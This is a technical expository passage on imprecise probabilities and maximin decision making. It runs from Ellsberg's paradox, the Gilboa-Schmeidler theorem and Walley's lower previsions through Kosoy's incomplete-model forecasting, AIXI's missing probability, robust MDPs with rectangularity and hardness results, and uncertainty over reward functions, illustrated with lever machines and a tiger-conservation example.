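Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution yields both preferences. If red, black and yellow have probabilities r, b and y, preferring red to black requires r > b. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires b + y > r + y, so b > r.

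These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in what happens when the ball is yellow, and within each pair both bets have the same result in that case. An agent that maximises its lower expectation makes these choices, as the last column shows. Adding a win on yellow removes the uncertainty about the chance of winning the bet on black, because black and yellow together always make up 60 balls, but it introduces uncertainty about the chance of winning the bet on red.

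In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people neither tend nor wish to follow Savage's axioms in such situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the pattern as a robust finding for many experimental subjects, though some experiments suggest that it is rarer than researchers usually assume. It also reports a rival explanation by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein: people who offer bets in ordinary life often have some advantage, so subjects may be applying a habit of suspicion to an urn that nobody has rigged. A game-theoretic model with precise probabilities can reproduce their choices. If this explanation is right, the experiments are better evidence of how people treat strangers who offer bets than of how they represent ignorance.

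Another argument for sets is that they can reflect how much evidence supports a belief. Suppose an agent has watched one coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and has never seen another coin tossed. An agent with precise probabilities may well give heads a probability of 1/2 for both. With credal sets, the probabilities of heads can all be close to 1/2 for the tested coin and range from 0 to 1 for the untested one. Precise beliefs about the two coins can still differ in how they respond to new tosses, since a few more results would hardly change the first belief but could change the second a lot. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this difference doesn't justify preferring to bet on the tested coin.

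Philosophers disagree about whether an agent with little evidence must have an imprecise belief or may have one. According to Mahtani, James Joyce takes the stricter view. On this view, if all you know is that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8, your credal set should cover the whole range. But if you also know that the coin came from a bag in which every coin with chance v has a partner with chance 1 − v, a precise credence of 1/2 is acceptable.

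### The theorem of Gilboa and Schmeidler

Savage had shown which preferences amount to maximising expected utility under one distribution. Gilboa and Schmeidler did the same for lower expectations in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, published 1989). In their setting, an act assigns a lottery with known chances to each state of the world. Two acts can therefore be mixed. An equal mixture of f and h gives, in every state, the lottery of f or the lottery of h with equal probability.

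The usual independence axiom requires that if someone prefers f to g, they also prefer a mixture of f with any third act h to the same mixture of g with h. It plays the role of Savage's sure-thing principle. Ellsberg's urn shows why one might reject it. Let a winning bet have utility 1. A bet on black and a bet on yellow both have a lower expectation of 0, so a maximin agent is indifferent between them. Mix each of them equally with a bet on yellow:

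- Half black and half yellow wins with probability 1/2 if the ball is either colour, so its lower expectation is 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/3.
- Half yellow and half yellow is still a bet on yellow, with a lower expectation of 0.

Independence would require the agent to be indifferent between these mixtures as well. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging. They weaken the axiom to *certainty-independence*, which covers only mixtures with a constant act. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state, so it cannot hedge anything. For example, suppose each bet is mixed equally with a ticket that wins with probability 1/2 whichever ball is drawn. Both mixtures have a lower expectation of 1/4, so the agent remains indifferent between them.

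They also add an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*, under which an agent that is indifferent between f and g must like any mixture of the two at least as much as f. The remaining axioms are standard. The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive and continuous. An act that is at least as good as another in every state is also at least as good overall.

As Gilboa and Schmeidler prove, preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a credal set C such that the agent weakly prefers f to g if and only if

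min over p in C of E_p[u(f)] ≥ min over p in C of E_p[u(g)].

The utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The set C is also unique, as long as the agent strictly prefers some act to another. If the full independence axiom holds, C contains only one distribution and the agent maximises ordinary expected utility.

The proof first applies the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to constant acts to obtain the utility function u. It then gives every other act the value of a constant act that the agent considers equally good. Certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion together make this valuation superadditive. A separation theorem then shows that for each act there is a distribution under which that act's expected utility equals its value and every other act's expected utility is at least as high as that other act's value. C is the closed convex hull of these distributions.

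A reinforcement learner whose preferences between policies satisfy the axioms follows the maximin rule for some credal set C. As with Savage's theorem, the axioms don't guarantee that this set is sensible, so it may include distributions that the evidence excludes or omit the true one. Gilboa and Schmeidler also mention a reading in which C is the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem. Under that reading, the theorem gives a foundation for the minimax criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950 for cases without a known prior.

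### Levi's permissible probabilities and Walley's prices

Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the requirement that an agent can compare any two acts. Two earlier lines of work on sets of distributions drop it. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who originated the term "credal set" and developed his theory from the 1970s onward, holds that some options are not comparable. *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi, 1999) distinguishes two situations that involve a set of distributions. Probability is imprecise when a person is committed to a single probability but cannot say exactly what it is, perhaps because introspection gives only one or two decimal places. It is indeterminate when the person knows exactly what they believe and regards several distributions as permissible, because the evidence rules none of them out. Credal sets are meant to represent indeterminate probability here.

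Levi also argued that the set should be convex. He held that someone torn between p and q should not rule out any possible way of resolving the conflict, and that every weighted average of p and q is a possible resolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* finds his reasons for the second claim unclear. It also notes that events can be independent under both p and q but dependent under an average of them, as with the two tosses from the box. Adding the averages to the set leaves every lower expectation unchanged, but this mathematical reason for convexity is of limited use to Levi because he rejects the maximin rule.

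The statistician Peter Walley gave the most complete theory in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. He interpreted lower expectations as prices and called them *lower previsions*. Miranda explains in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* that the lower prevision of a gamble is the highest price below which a person would buy it, and the upper prevision is the lowest price above which they would sell it. With Ellsberg's urn, a cautious person buys the bet on red for anything under $33.33 and sells it for anything over $33.33. They pay nothing for the bet on black and want at least $66.67 to sell it. At $40, they would neither buy nor sell the bet on black.

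A precise agent cannot refuse both sides of a bet in this way, because if buying at some price has a negative expected value, selling at that price has a positive one. Bob had this problem with Omega's questions in the previous section, where one of two bets always looked worth taking.

Prices must meet two conditions. The first is that they avoid sure loss, which means that no combination of acceptable trades loses money whatever happens. Someone who would pay $40 for each of the bets on red, black and yellow breaks this condition, since the three bets together cost $120 and always return $100. The second condition, *coherence*, is stricter and requires each price to be at least as high as the other prices imply. Suppose someone would pay $30 for the bet on black and $30 for the bet on yellow, but at most $50 for the bet on "black or yellow". These prices avoid sure loss, but buying the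 first two bets for $60 gives the same payoff as the third, so the person should be willing to pay at least $60 for the third. Coherence therefore requires superadditivity, which earlier followed from taking a minimum.

Walley's prices and credal sets are equivalent ways to represent a belief. Buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lower expectations of some set of distributions. If the buying and selling prices are equal for every gamble, the set contains a single distribution.

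### Hypotheses about part of the world

Suppose an agent observes an infinite sequence of zeros and ones and suspects that every even-numbered observation is 1. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution over sequences under which each even-numbered observation is 1 with probability 1. The odd-numbered observations may be random, follow a complicated rule, or be chosen by an opponent. The event "the second observation is 1" therefore has lower and upper probability 1, while "the first observation is 1" has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1.

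As in the coin-guessing game, an agent that knows this much can guarantee about half of the available reward. If it also chooses its guesses for the odd positions by tossing a coin whose outcome the environment cannot depend on, its lower expectation rises to about three quarters, without its having to model those positions.

A Bayesian mixture of complete hypotheses may fail to learn a pattern that covers only some of the observations, even if one of its hypotheses includes that pattern. Suppose the true sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1, ... and the agent starts with even odds on two hypotheses. Under the first, odd observations are fair coin tosses and even ones are always 1. Under the second, odd observations are always 0 and each even one is 1 with probability 0.6. Each pair of observations has probability 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.6 under the second, so the odds shift toward the second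 by a factor of 1.2 per pair. After 26 pairs, the second has a probability above 99 percent. The agent then predicts a 1 at the next even position with a probability of only about 0.6, although every even observation so far has been 1. Adding a hypothesis that predicts both the odd and even observations correctly would fix this prior, but with many partial patterns, the prior needs a hypothesis for each combination of them.

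Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, proves that a forecaster can learn partial patterns directly. An incomplete model is a convex set of distributions over infinite sequences. For any countable list of such models, there is a forecaster that converges to every model on the list that contains the true distribution. That is, for each such model M, the distance between the forecast and M, conditional on the observations so far, goes to 0 with probability 1. The theorem holds even if an adversary picks the distribution from within M and lets it depend on the forecasts.

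The distance compares expected values of quantities that do not vary too sharply from one sequence to another. Kosoy rescales it at every step, because otherwise two forecasts that share a long past would count as close however much they disagreed about the future. The choice of scale determines how far ahead the forecasts become reliable. In Kosoy's example, every second observation repeats the one before it. The forecaster's probability for such a repetition, any fixed number of steps ahead, goes to 1. Incomplete models can also restrict observations without fixing them. For example, a model can require the next number to be odd, or require each of three readings from a noisy sensor to have a probability of at least 0.1.

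The proof treats forecasts as prices in a betting market. Each incomplete model has gamblers whose bets are profitable if the model is true. A fixed-point theorem shows that the forecaster can set prices at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, so each gambler's total winnings are bounded. If the forecasts kept disagreeing with a true model, that model's gamblers would win without limit, which would contradict this bound.

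The forecaster's hypotheses are sets of distributions, but it issues a single distribution at each step. It avoids the mixture's mistake because its successive forecasts need not be updates of one fixed prior. The guarantee is weaker than the classical one for Bayesian prediction, which covers the whole future at once when the true distribution is in the class. Kosoy also proves no rate of convergence and does not consider how much computation the forecaster needs. The forecaster observes but does not act.

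### Missing probability in AIXI

Sets of distributions also appear in the theory of AIXI, which was not designed to use them. AIXI's mixture includes programs that eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify and remove all of them. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to the possible next percepts may therefore add up to less than 1. Researchers have usually interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, but Wyeth and Hutter propose interpreting it as ignorance about what comes next.

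In one example, a predictor assigns probability 1/4 to the first bit being 0 and 1/4 to it being 1, leaving 1/2 unassigned. It treats every later bit as a fair coin flip. If the unassigned half means death, there is a 1/2 probability that the sequence ends before the first bit. If it means ignorance, the predictor represents every distribution that can be made by allocating the unassigned half, and the probability that the first bit is 1 lies between 1/4 and 3/4.

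Wyeth and Hutter compute expected utility with the Choquet integral, which adds up, over all levels b, the lower probability that utility reaches b. For credal sets in general, the result can differ from the lower expectation, which is the correct value. In Walley's counterexample, two fair coins are tossed, and the connection between the tosses is unknown. The expected number of heads is 1 under every distribution in the set. But the lower probability of at least one head is 1/2 and that of two heads is 0, so the Choquet integral gives 1/2. The credal sets that arise from AIXI's missing probability have a special structure that makes the Choquet integral equal the lower expectation.

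If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, this lower expectation is the same as AIXI's standard value. In the worst case, all the missing probability goes to futures with no further reward, which have the same value as death. Standard AIXI can thus be described as a maximin agent. If 0 is not a possible reward, reading the missing probability as death and reading it as ignorance give different values. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 probability of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Always taking action 1 has value 1 on either reading. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 has value only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst possible future still gives a reward of 1 per step, so always taking action 2 has value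 4/3 and is the better choice.

Reading the missing probability as ignorance has the technical advantage that a program can approximate the lower expectation from below for any continuous, nonnegative utility function that can itself be approximated from below by a program. This is not possible in general under the death reading with negative rewards. Wyeth and Hutter note that earlier methods of approximating AIXI rely on a weaker property, so their result does not directly improve those methods. They also concede that reading the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, and that one might instead look for a principled way to rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

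AIXI's missing probability can express only some kinds of ignorance. A program that stops because it cannot predict the first observation makes no prediction about the second one either. These predictors therefore cannot represent the hypothesis that every even-numbered observation is 1 while the odd-numbered ones could be anything. Since the hypothesis leaves the first observation unconstrained, all of the probability would be missing from the start, and the resulting credal set would contain every distribution.

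## How does an agent plan against a set of environments?

The forecaster in the previous section only observes, but an agent's actions affect which histories are likely. Describing the agent's beliefs therefore requires a separate credal set for each policy it might follow. A *law* is a function Λ that maps each policy π to its credal set Λ(π) over infinite histories.

### Building a law

The usual construction starts with a set E of environments. Each environment μ in E, combined with the policy π, gives one distribution over histories, written μ^π. Λ(π) is the closed convex hull of these distributions, so it contains all of them, their weighted averages, and the limits of such averages.

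Suppose the agent gets two pulls and has no idea whether it faces the lever machine from the first section (0.5 on the left, 0.8 on the right) or its mirror image. The policy "switch", which starts on the left and moves to the right only after getting nothing, can produce four histories:

| | left, coin; left, coin | left, coin; left, nothing | left, nothing; right, coin | left, nothing; right, nothing |
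|---|---|---|---|---|
| **original** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| **mirror image** | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For "switch", the law returns the line segment between the two rows, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For "always right", it returns a segment between two other distributions, which are over different histories.

Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation of utility:

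max over π of min over p in Λ(π) of E_p[U].

Averages and limits never lower the worst case, so the agent can compare policies environment by environment. With the same weights as before (2/3 on the first pull and 1/3 on the second), the expected utilities are:

| Policy | Original | Mirror image | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| always right | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| switch | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
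| left once, then right once | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| toss a fair coin between "switch" and its mirror image | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.665 |

No policy can guarantee more than 0.665, because none averages more than that over the two machines. Whichever lever the agent chooses, the first pull pays with an average probability of 0.65, and what the agent learns from it can raise the average for the second pull to at most 0.695. A precise agent that gives the original machine a probability of 60 percent would start with the right lever, switch if it got nothing, and expect 0.688, but it would get only 0.55 on the mirror-image machine.

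The policy in the last row needs a coin, and the machine's behavior must not depend on how the coin lands. Infra-Bayesian texts usually allow only deterministic policies and treat any random device as part of the environment, so the agent's hypotheses have to specify whether the device is reliable.

A best policy exists if the sets of actions and observations are finite and γ is below 1. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves this for MDPs with uncertain transitions, and the same argument works for laws built from environments. Discounting makes the utility from late rounds negligible, so expected utility in any one environment varies continuously with the policy. A policy's guarantee, which is its minimum expected utility over the environments, can jump. But if a sequence of policies converges and their guarantees also converge, the limit policy's guarantee is at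 least as high as the limit of their guarantees. Since the set of policies is compact, some policy attains the highest guarantee.

### Robust MDPs and their recursion

This theorem doesn't provide a way to find the policy, which may depend on the whole history. Planning becomes manageable when there are states, as with ordinary environments. A *robust MDP* has finite sets of states and actions, with a reward r(s, a) and a credal set T(s, a) of distributions over the next state for each state s and action a. In each round, some distribution in T(s, a) produces the next state. The choice of distribution may depend on everything that has happened so far, so an environment can fit a robust MDP without being an MDP itself. The set of all environments that fit gives a law, by the construction above.

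The credal sets often come from data. With a limited number of recorded transitions, one can estimate each probability and put an interval around it. Planning with the estimates alone is risky because the best policy for them may do badly if the true probabilities are slightly different. Grand-Clément points out that the guarantee is as reliable as the intervals. If the sets contain the true transition probabilities with probability 95 percent, then with at least that probability the maximin policy's expected return is no lower than its worst-case value over the sets.

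Suppose first that there are finitely many rounds. In the last one, the best the agent can do in state s is the highest r(s, a). In the round before, each action brings an immediate reward and then a next state whose value the agent already knows. The worst distribution in T(s, a) is the one that makes the expected value of the next state lowest. The agent therefore works backwards, and with an infinite horizon the values satisfy

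V(s) = maxₐ min_θ [r(s, a) + γ E_θ V(s′)], with θ ranging over T(s, a).

V is a sum of discounted rewards, so the quantity comparable to the utility U is (1 − γ)V. If every T(s, a) contains only one distribution, the minimum disappears and the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation for MDPs.

The equation has exactly one solution. If two candidate value functions differ by at most d in every state, applying the right-hand side to both leaves them at most γd apart, so applying it repeatedly to any initial guess converges to V. With γ = 0.9, the error falls by a factor of ten every 22 repetitions. Each repetition requires minimizing a linear function over each credal set. If a set has finitely many corners, the agent only has to check the corners.

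To see that V is the best guarantee, let π\* be the policy that takes a maximising action in each state. Whatever distribution in T(s, a) applies, the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state is at least V(s). Applying this round by round shows that after n rounds the expected discounted reward so far, plus γⁿ times the expected value of the current state, is at least V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The second term vanishes as n grows, so π\* guarantees V(s₀). Now suppose that the worst distribution in T(s, a) applies after every action in every state. Then the inequality is reversed for every policy, so none can guarantee more than V(s₀).

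The policy π\* is *stationary* and deterministic, which means that an agent following it always takes the same action in the same state. The agent therefore doesn't need to keep any record of the past. The policy is also best from every starting state.

### The tigers

For example, a conservation group might manage a tiger population that is either surviving or locally extinct. Each year, the group can pay for anti-poaching patrols or do nothing. With patrols, the population has a 0.06 probability of dying out that year. Without them, the risk depends on how well the main groups of tigers are connected, which is hard to measure and changes with the supply of prey. The group's best estimate is a risk of 0.20 if connectivity is 25 percent and 0.08 if it is 50 percent, and it has no grounds for assigning probabilities to the values in between. This is a robust MDP with two states, in which only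 the action "do nothing" in the surviving state has more than one possible transition distribution.

Suppose there is only one decision, extinction is a loss of 1, and patrols add a loss of 0.10. Managing the population with patrols has an expected loss of 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.20 at worst and 0.14 at the midpoint of the range. The maximin agent therefore chooses patrols, while a precise agent that takes 0.14 as the probability of extinction does nothing. With these probabilities, the maximin agent chooses patrols if they add a loss of less than 0.14, and the precise agent does so only if they add less than 0.08.

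Suppose the agent makes two annual decisions, every year-end without tigers adds a loss of 1, and there is no discount. Extinction in the first year then gives a total loss of 2. The group applies the recursion to losses, so the maximum and the minimum swap places. If the tigers survive the first year, the maximin agent faces a loss of 0.16 in the second. Managing in the first year therefore gives a loss of 0.10 + 0.06 · 2 + 0.94 · 0.16 = 0.37.

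| | Maximin agent | Precise agent (0.14) |
|---|---|---|
| second year, manage | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| second year, do nothing | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| first year, manage | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| first year, do nothing | 0.53 | 0.40 |

Both agents now choose patrols in the first year and disagree only about the second. If the decisions continue indefinitely with γ = 0.9, and each year's loss is counted at the start of that year, patrolling every year gives a total discounted loss of 4.16, while doing nothing gives between 4.19 and 6.43. Patrols are then the better choice for every probability in the range, so the agents agree. Imprecision changes a decision only if the range includes probabilities that favour different actions.

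### Rectangularity

The second half of the proof relied on the worst distribution being possible for every state and action at once. Robust MDPs allow this because each T(s, a) is a separate set. Researchers usually describe the distributions as picked by an imaginary opponent called "nature". A set of transition rules is *rectangular* if nature's choice in one place never restricts its choice in another, just as any horizontal position in a rectangle can be paired with any vertical position. In the sa-rectangular version, nature chooses separately for every state and action. In the s-rectangular version, it chooses separately for every state, but the distributions for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

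Grand-Clément traces the modern sa-rectangular model to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), who also gave algorithms for the minimisation step with several common kinds of sets. The name "s-rectangular" comes from Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), who proved that without rectangularity the best policy may have to depend on the history.

A small example, equivalent to one of Grand-Clément's, shows how the recursion can fail. A coin lands heads with an unknown probability p between 0 and 1. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and makes one decision. In the first state it receives 1 if the coin lands tails, whatever it does. In the second it can either pass and receive 0, or bet on heads and win or lose 1. The recursion takes the worst p for each state separately. In the first state this is p = 1, so the state is worth 0. In the second it is p = 0, so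 the agent should pass, and the state is also worth 0.

But the same coin cannot always land heads and always land tails. Suppose the agent bets with probability 1/2 when it is in the second state. Its expected reward before it knows the starting state is

½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = ¼

for every p. The bet hedges the risk in the first state. The recursion's policy still delivers the 0 it promises, since allowing nature extra combinations can only make the worst case worse, but it misses a guarantee of 1/4. The best policy also depends on the starting point here. An agent that knows from the outset that it is in the second state should always pass, while one that plans for both states should sometimes bet.

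In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément proves that the recursion, with randomised actions allowed, gives the right value for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor if and only if the convex hull of the set is s-rectangular. For a convex set, a policy that is best from every starting distribution exists if and only if the set is s-rectangular.

The recursion may still work for some reward functions when the set isn't rectangular. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) shows that, whenever it does, there is a rectangular set that gives the same evaluations and the same best policies. A modeller may find the original set a more natural description of the evidence, but the agent will still act as if the set were rectangular.

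### When nature chooses

For the two lever machines, the best guarantee depends on when nature chooses:

| Nature chooses | Best guarantee | A policy that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| the machine, once and for all | 0.665 | first lever at random, then switch after getting nothing |
| the machine, before each pull | 0.65 | a lever at random each time |
| the chosen lever's odds, after seeing the agent's choice | 0.50 | any |

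In the first row, nature's choice stays the same for both pulls, so the agent can learn from the first. The second row corresponds to an s-rectangular set. The result of the first pull no longer helps the agent choose the second lever, but randomising still helps, since one lever always has the better odds. The third row is the sa-rectangular robust MDP, in which either lever can have a probability of 0.5 whenever the agent pulls it, so the model no longer includes the fact that one of the levers is good.

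The loss from ignoring such links can be large. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions always leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other always leads to a bad state with reward 0, after which the agent returns to the start and chooses again. The agent doesn't know which action is which. The best stationary policy randomises equally between them, for a discounted total of 2.37 when γ = 0.9. An agent with a memory tries one action, sees where it leads, and chooses correctly from then on, for a total of 4.29. But if nature may swap the actions before every choice, memory doesn't help and randomising is the best policy.

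For sa-rectangular sets, the value is the same whether nature picks one transition rule at the start or picks again in every round, because a single rule that contains the worst distribution for each state and action is already as bad as anything that changes over time. For other sets, timing can matter even when the agent has no decisions to make. Suppose an agent in a two-state environment gets 1 whenever the state stays the same. Nature can send both states to the first state, send both to the second, or mix these two rules. If nature alternates between the two rules, the state always changes and the agent gets nothing. If nature has to keep to one mixture, the agent gets at least 1/2 per round on average from the second round on.

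Planning can be simpler when the agent's opponent, nature, chooses again in every round. If nature observes the state before each choice, only the sets for individual states matter, not any links between them, so a stationary policy is best. That policy may still need to randomise if nature chooses before the agent acts. If nature chooses an environment only once, the agent can use a more sophisticated plan but may be unable to compute it.

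### What becomes hard without rectangularity

Even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems widely regarded as intractable. Grand-Clément adapts a proof based on round trips through a network of cities. Nature chooses the probability of each step between connected cities. For every city, the probabilities of leaving must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities of arriving. The agent has no choices and gets 1 whenever it is in its home city, so the worst case delays each return as long as possible. With n cities, the agent's expected total can fall as low as 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if some round trip visits every city exactly once. Deciding whether a network has such a trip is a classic NP-hard problem. The set isn't rectangular, because the condition on arrivals connects Nature's choices in different cities.

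An agent with a short list of candidate models can easily evaluate a policy by computing the policy's value under each model and taking the lowest. Finding the best policy may still be hard. Yan Li proves this for just two models in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025). The problem has n stages with costs w₁ to wₙ, and at each stage the agent chooses between two actions. Under the first model, action 0 incurs the stage's cost and action 1 is free. The second model reverses this. A deterministic policy divides the costs into two groups, and its worst-case loss is the larger of the two sums. This loss can be as low as half the total cost exactly when the costs can be split into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether they can is NP-hard.

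Randomising equally at every stage would give half of the total without solving the puzzle. Li therefore constructs a second version in which each stage has another choice, and any randomising incurs an extra penalty under at least one of the models. Finding the best randomised policy is then NP-hard too. Li also constructs a two-model problem with a policy that is better than all nearby policies but worse than the best one, so a method that improves policies in small steps can get stuck there.

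These results cover only policies that depend on the current state and the round. That restriction matters a lot in Li's first problem, because the outcome of the first stage reveals which model is true. An agent that remembers this outcome can avoid every later loss, so it loses at most w₁. Li excludes such policies because the memory they need can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. The results therefore rule out a general and efficient method for finding the best memoryless policy, but they don't show that every small set of environments is hard to plan against.

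Even with rectangular transitions, finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard if the costs are also uncertain and the set of possible cost functions is finite but not rectangular, according to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026).

### The game against nature

A robust MDP is equivalent to a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players see the state. The agent picks an action a, nature picks a distribution from T(s, a), and the next state is a random draw from that distribution. The agent tries to maximise the discounted reward and nature tries to minimise it. The recursion computes the value of this game. If we hold the agent's policy fixed, nature faces an ordinary MDP, in which its actions are the distributions it can pick. This is why, with rectangular sets, evaluating a policy is no harder in principle than solving an MDP. (Learning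 theorists can also borrow algorithms for games against an unknown opponent, whose regret bounds a later section covers.)

For sa-rectangular sets, unlike in most games, it doesn't matter who commits first. The agent gets V(s₀) whether it announces its policy and nature responds, or nature announces a transition rule P\* and the agent responds. Grand-Clément's explanation is that nature can find the worst distribution for each state and action without knowing which action the agent will take. The order also doesn't matter for s-rectangular sets that are closed and convex, but the proof needs a minimax theorem.

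It follows that π\* is also an optimal policy in the ordinary MDP with transition rule P\*. In the tiger example, the maximin agent acts like a precise agent that is certain the risk without patrols is 0.20. P\* depends on the rewards. A farmer who loses livestock to the tigers and gains from their extinction would have the same credal set, but the farmer's worst case is a risk of 0.08. A single pessimistic prior can therefore reproduce the maximin agent's choice in one decision problem, but the same prior generally won't work when the reward function changes.

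With s-rectangular sets, knowing P\* isn't enough to find the policy. When nature picks one of the lever machines before each pull, its best strategy is to pick each with probability 1/2. Both levers then pay with probability 0.65, so a precise agent with this belief considers every policy equally good, including "always right". But only choosing each lever with probability 1/2 guarantees 0.65 whatever nature does. The required probabilities can be irrational even in tiny problems. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and γ = 1/2 in which the agent must take the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. An algorithm can approximate such a policy as closely as needed but cannot express it exactly with fractions.

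### Merging states

A robust MDP can also replace an ordinary MDP that is too large to solve. We sort the states of the large MDP into groups and treat each group as one state. For a group g and an action a, each state in g has a probability distribution over the groups that a can lead to, and T(g, a) is the closed convex hull of these distributions. If the states in a group have different rewards, we use the lowest.

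The tiger model can arise this way. The large MDP has three states: extinct, surviving with 25 percent connectivity, and surviving with 50 percent connectivity. Merging the last two gives a single surviving state, in which doing nothing leads to extinction with a probability anywhere from 0.08 to 0.20. With ten levels each for connectivity, prey and rainfall, the large MDP would have 1,001 states, and the merged one would still have two.

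The probabilities of the next group belong to the credal set whatever state the large MDP is in. The large MDP is therefore one of the environments that fit the robust MDP, so any reward a policy guarantees in the robust MDP is also guaranteed in the large one. The group can be sure that patrols keep the expected loss from one decision at or below 0.16, without knowing how connectivity changes from year to year.

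An ordinary MDP on the merged states offers no such assurance. It needs a single probability of extinction for the surviving state, and the correct value depends on how often each level of connectivity occurs, which may depend on the history and the group's policy. A planner that uses 0.14 calculates an expected loss of 0.14 from doing nothing, but the actual average loss is 0.20 if connectivity is 25 percent.

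The agent gives up some performance for this guarantee. An agent that could observe a connectivity of 50 percent would do nothing and lose 0.08, half as much as the agent with the merged model. Merging very different states can also make the credal sets so wide that the guarantee is useless. The method works best when the details it leaves out have little effect on which group comes next, or when the same action is good across the whole range.

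### Hidden states

Not every law comes from a robust MDP whose states the agent can observe. One example is the law for two lever machines, where nature picks one of the machines at the start and cannot change it. A robust MDP would have to allow both odds for a lever at every pull, even if the state recorded the entire history, so nature could switch machines between pulls. Representing this law requires a state that the agent cannot see.

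A *partially observed* robust MDP adds a credal set of distributions over the initial state and a rule that gives the agent an observation for each state. In the lever example, the hidden part of the state is which machine the agent faces. The initial credal set contains every distribution over the two machines, and all later probabilities are precise. Nature can no longer change the machine, so the best guarantee is 0.665 again.

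The same construction works for any law built from a set of environments. Each state pairs an environment that fits the law with the history so far. The initial credal set contains every distribution over these environments, with an empty history. After an action, the environment in the state gives precise probabilities for the next observation, so all of the Knightian uncertainty is in the initial state. The new observation is added to the history, and the agent sees only that observation.

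Conversely, a partially observed robust MDP gives a law. Each rule for picking one distribution from each credal set, where the pick may depend on the past states and actions, defines an environment, because it fixes the probability of every observation given the history and the latest action. The closed convex hull construction turns the set of all these environments into a law. Converting a law to a partially observed robust MDP and back returns the original law, so the two descriptions can express the same hypotheses.

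The equivalence is of limited use for computation. The states in the construction include whole environments and histories, so there are usually infinitely many of them. The recursion for V also does not apply directly, because the agent does not know which state it is in. To plan efficiently, the agent needs a law with a small number of states that it can observe or work out from the history.

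## What changes when the reward function is uncertain?

The tiger managers in the previous section knew what they wanted and were unsure only about the transitions. An agent can also be unsure about the reward function r, for instance because its users have never said exactly what they want. We start with the easiest case, in which the agent knows the environment μ and is unsure only about r.

### When the average reward function is enough

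A precise agent gives each candidate reward function r a probability p(r). Once it knows μ, a policy π fixes the probability P(x) of every history x, whatever r is. Write U_r for the utility computed from r, and r̄ = Σ p(r) r for the average reward function. Utility is a weighted sum of rewards, so averaging the reward functions averages the utilities:

Σ_r p(r) Σ_x P(x) U_r(x) = Σ_x P(x) Σ_r p(r) U_r(x) = Σ_x P(x) U_r̄(x).

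(For infinite histories the sum over x is an expectation.) The agent therefore ranks policies exactly as if it were certain of r̄.

In the original lever machine, the left lever pays a coin with probability 0.5 and the right lever with probability 0.8. The agent assigns probability 0.6 to working for the gambler, who wants coins, and 0.4 to working for the owner, who gets 1 whenever a pull pays nothing, so its average reward function gives 0.6 for a coin and 0.4 for nothing. Under this function, the right lever is worth 0.8 · 0.6 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.56 and the left one 0.5, so the agent always pulls the right lever.

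Using r̄ in place of r works only if the agent will learn nothing more about r. If the agent saw its rewards, it could tell after one pull whether it worked for the gambler or the owner. It could then pull right for the gambler and left for the owner, for an average reward of 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.68 per pull. An agent that treated r̄ as the true reward function would assign no value to learning which of them it worked for.

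### Three options and two reward functions

A set of reward functions does not reduce to a single function in this way. Suppose an agent must choose once between options A, B and C. One candidate reward function, r₁, gives them rewards of 1, 0 and 0.4, and the other, r₂, gives them 0, 1 and 0.4. In the table, an option's regret is how far its reward falls short of the best option's reward under the same function. The best option's reward is 1 under both functions.

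| Choice | Under r₁ | Under r₂ | Average | Guaranteed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| fair coin between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

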